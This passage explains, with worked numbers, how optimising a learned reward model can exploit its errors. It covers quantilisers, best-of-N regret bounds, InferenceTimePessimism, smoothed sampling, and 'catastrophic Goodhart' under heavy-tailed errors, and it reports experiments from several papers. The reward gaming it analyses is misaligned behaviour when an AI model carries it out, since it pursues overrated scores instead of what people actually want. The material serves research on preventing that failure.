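A developer can approximate a quantiliser by drawing M answers, keeping the top fraction q, and returning one of those at random. Best-of-100 is this procedure with M = 100 and q = 0.01. Drawing more answers at a fixed q doesn't weaken the guarantee. Even with a billion draws, the chance of returning the overrated response stays at or below 1 in 10,000, whereas best-of-N would almost certainly return it.

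Quantilisers are only as safe as their reference policy allows. If the reference policy causes a disaster 1% of the time, a limit of K = 100 doesn't rule out a disaster every time. If an agent quantilises each step separately, the limits also multiply, so with q = 0.5, a sequence of 20 steps can become about a million (2²⁰) times as likely as under the reference policy. Sampling whole sequences and quantilising once avoids this, but good long sequences may be too rare for the agent to find.

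### What the average squared error allows

The limit K depends on the single answer whose probability grows the most. Huang and colleagues use a more forgiving measure, the coverage coefficient, which averages the growth over the policy's own answers:

C = E_π[π(y)/π₀(y)].

C is never larger than K. A policy that always gives an answer with a reference probability of 1 in 100 has a coverage coefficient of 100. If s is the root mean squared error under the reference policy, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

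E_π[|e|] ≤ s × √C.

No method can avoid this dependence on coverage. Huang and colleagues prove that for any way of choosing responses and any achievable C of at least 16, there are rewards for which the regret against a policy with coverage C is at least s√C/4. An error of the same average size can therefore cause more regret when good answers are rarer under the reference policy. With s = 0.01, this lower bound is 0.025 for C = 100 and 0.25 for C = 10,000.

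For best-of-N sampling with rewards between 0 and 1, their upper limit on regret is, up to a constant factor,

C × ln(1/s)/N + s√N.

A larger number of draws is more likely to include a good answer, which lowers the first term, but also an answer with a large error, which raises the second. With C = 10 and s = 0.01, the two terms are equal at about 280 draws, where each is about 0.17. For comparison, s√C is 0.03.

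A better proof could not fully close the gap between these numbers. Whatever N a developer chooses, there are cases with good coverage in which best-of-N has a regret of about s^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, while the best methods achieve about s. For s = 0.01, these regrets are about 0.046 and 0.01. Best-of-N does better when the good policy also has a small K. With K = 10, about 46 draws lower the limit to roughly 0.07.

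N has to do two jobs in best-of-N sampling, finding good answers and avoiding overrated ones. Huang and colleagues propose a method called InferenceTimePessimism that separates these jobs. It aims for the policy

π(y) = π₀(y) × max(0, r̂(y) − t)/β,

where β sets the strength of the caution and the cut-off t makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy maximises the expected learned reward minus β(C − 1)/2, so it penalises the same coefficient that appears in the limit on the error. In practice, the method estimates t from a sample of answers, then draws new answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. With the right β, its regret is at most a constant times s√C, and drawing more answers never takes it above its guaranteed limit.

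With this method, probabilities grow in proportion to the learned reward, whereas with a KL penalty they grow exponentially. A KL penalty of 0.02 raises the probability of the rare answer D, which has an error of 0.90, from one in a million to 33%. With this method at β = 0.02, the new policy gives B almost every time, and D's probability rises to only about 1 in 67,000.

Huang and colleagues tested their method on the language model Phi-3-Mini with four reward models. The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over the reference policy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 8,192 draws.

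| Reward model (parameters) | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The method prevented the damage from the weakest reward model but added nothing with the two largest. The comparison somewhat favours the method, because the researchers chose the best β for each case but left N fixed. They suspect that the differences were small because answers in these tests are either right or wrong. The ideal policy then spreads its probability over all the correct answers, and its C and K are equal. In that case, best-of-N does nearly as well as any method.

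### Between the average and the maximum

The tilted average of Aminian and colleagues runs from the mean squared error at β = 0 to the square of the largest error as β grows. For A, B and C in equal proportions, plus the one-in-a-million answer D, its square root is:

| β | Square root of the tilted average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.065 |
| 10 | 0.067 |
| 20 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.82 |
| No limit | 0.90 |

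D hardly affects the average until β approaches 17, where exp(β × 0.90²) reaches a million and cancels out D's rarity.

Aminian and colleagues use the same β to smooth best-of-N sampling. Their version draws N answers and returns one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(β × r̂). As β grows, this becomes ordinary best-of-N. They prove that with unlimited draws, the regret of the smoothed version is at most

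√ε_β × (√C_r̂ + √C_r*) + ln(C_r*)/β,

where ε_β is the tilted average, and C_r̂ and C_r* are one divided by the reference probability of the top answers under the learned and true rewards. A smaller β makes the error term less sensitive to rare mistakes but raises the last term, because the method then exploits the learned reward less fully. For ordinary best-of-N, the last term disappears and √ε_β becomes the largest error, the smallest valid δ.

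Aminian and colleagues point out that their limit for best-of-N stays finite as N grows, unlike the s√N limit of Huang and colleagues. However, best-of-N with unlimited draws maximises the learned reward, so the single-choice theorem already limits its regret to 2δ. The limit from Aminian and colleagues is never smaller than 2δ, since both coverage terms are at least 1. For A, B and C alone, their limit is 0.28, while 2δ is 0.16.

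The limit for the smoothed version is also very loose when the top-scoring answer is rare. With D present and β = 10, C_r̂ is a million and the limit is 67, but the actual regret is 0.039 because D's probability rises to only 1 in 43,000. If we replace C_r̂ with the coverage coefficient of the smoothed policy itself, which is about 1.7, and use the root mean squared error, the same kind of argument gives a limit of 0.31. So smoothing does protect against D, even though the published limit is too loose to show it.

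In a small experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model and a language model as judge, smoothing reduced the damage from large N when the reward model was weak. This fits the calculation above.

### Errors with heavy tails

A policy that makes no answer more than K times as likely as the reference policy does has a KL divergence from it of at most ln K. But a policy with a tiny KL divergence can still make a few very rare answers billions of times as likely. Whether this is dangerous depends on how large the errors on those answers are.

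Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study errors with heavy tails. The tail of an error X is the probability that X exceeds x, and it is heavy if

exp(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

The error has a heavy tail if extreme errors become rarer more slowly than any exponential rate. If the learned reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high expected learned reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

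The proof picks a threshold T and shifts a small amount of probability to outcomes with errors above T. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for x ≥ 1, and a policy raises the chance of an error above T to 10/T. The average error then rises by about 15, whatever the value of T.

| Threshold T | Original chance of a larger error | New chance | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 |
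| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

As the threshold rises, the policy has to produce extreme errors less often, so the KL divergence falls towards zero. If the chance of an error above x were exp(−x) instead, the same shift would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats at every threshold, because extreme errors would be much rarer under the original distribution.

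If the true reward has a light tail, a policy this close to the reference policy can't have a much higher true reward. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for cases where the learned reward rises without limit while the true reward gets no better. They prove that such policies exist but don't prove that training will find them. They think that with an ordinary KL penalty, the KL divergence and the learned reward are more likely to grow together, which might allow the true reward to grow too.

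A uniform bound δ on the error rules out heavy tails, because P(X > x) is 0 for every x above δ. A small KL divergence can then change the average error only slightly, by the inequality for bounded errors. Light tails are a weaker condition, but they also make the change in the average error vanish as the KL divergence approaches zero.

Light tails alone don't guarantee a good result under stronger optimisation. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens if the error and the true reward are independent, both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit. Without independence, this can fail. In one of their examples, the true reward follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The error has standard deviation 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Among the highest-scoring answers, ordinary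 ones with large positive errors are then far more common than excellent ones. Kwa and colleagues give 0 as the limit of the average true reward when one selects for ever higher scores. The limit appears to be 1, because answers with a true reward near 1 need a slightly smaller error to reach the same score, but the average stops growing in either case.

To see which kind of tail real reward models have, the researchers used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, which suggests a light tail. The researchers also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but was extremely unlikely under the chat model. A model that gave this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model, and its average learned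 reward would be only about 0.02 higher.

These results describe the tail of the learned reward, which is only indirect evidence about the error. The search also covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw true performance fall under heavy optimisation, so Kwa and colleagues think the errors in reward models probably depend on the true reward, which makes even light-tailed errors harmful.

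A reward model with a limited input length can't strictly have a heavy tail, because it has finitely many inputs and therefore a highest score. Its errors can still follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values, and the argument then holds up to the largest error. Clipping the learned reward would remove the extreme scores, but it can introduce new errors. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.
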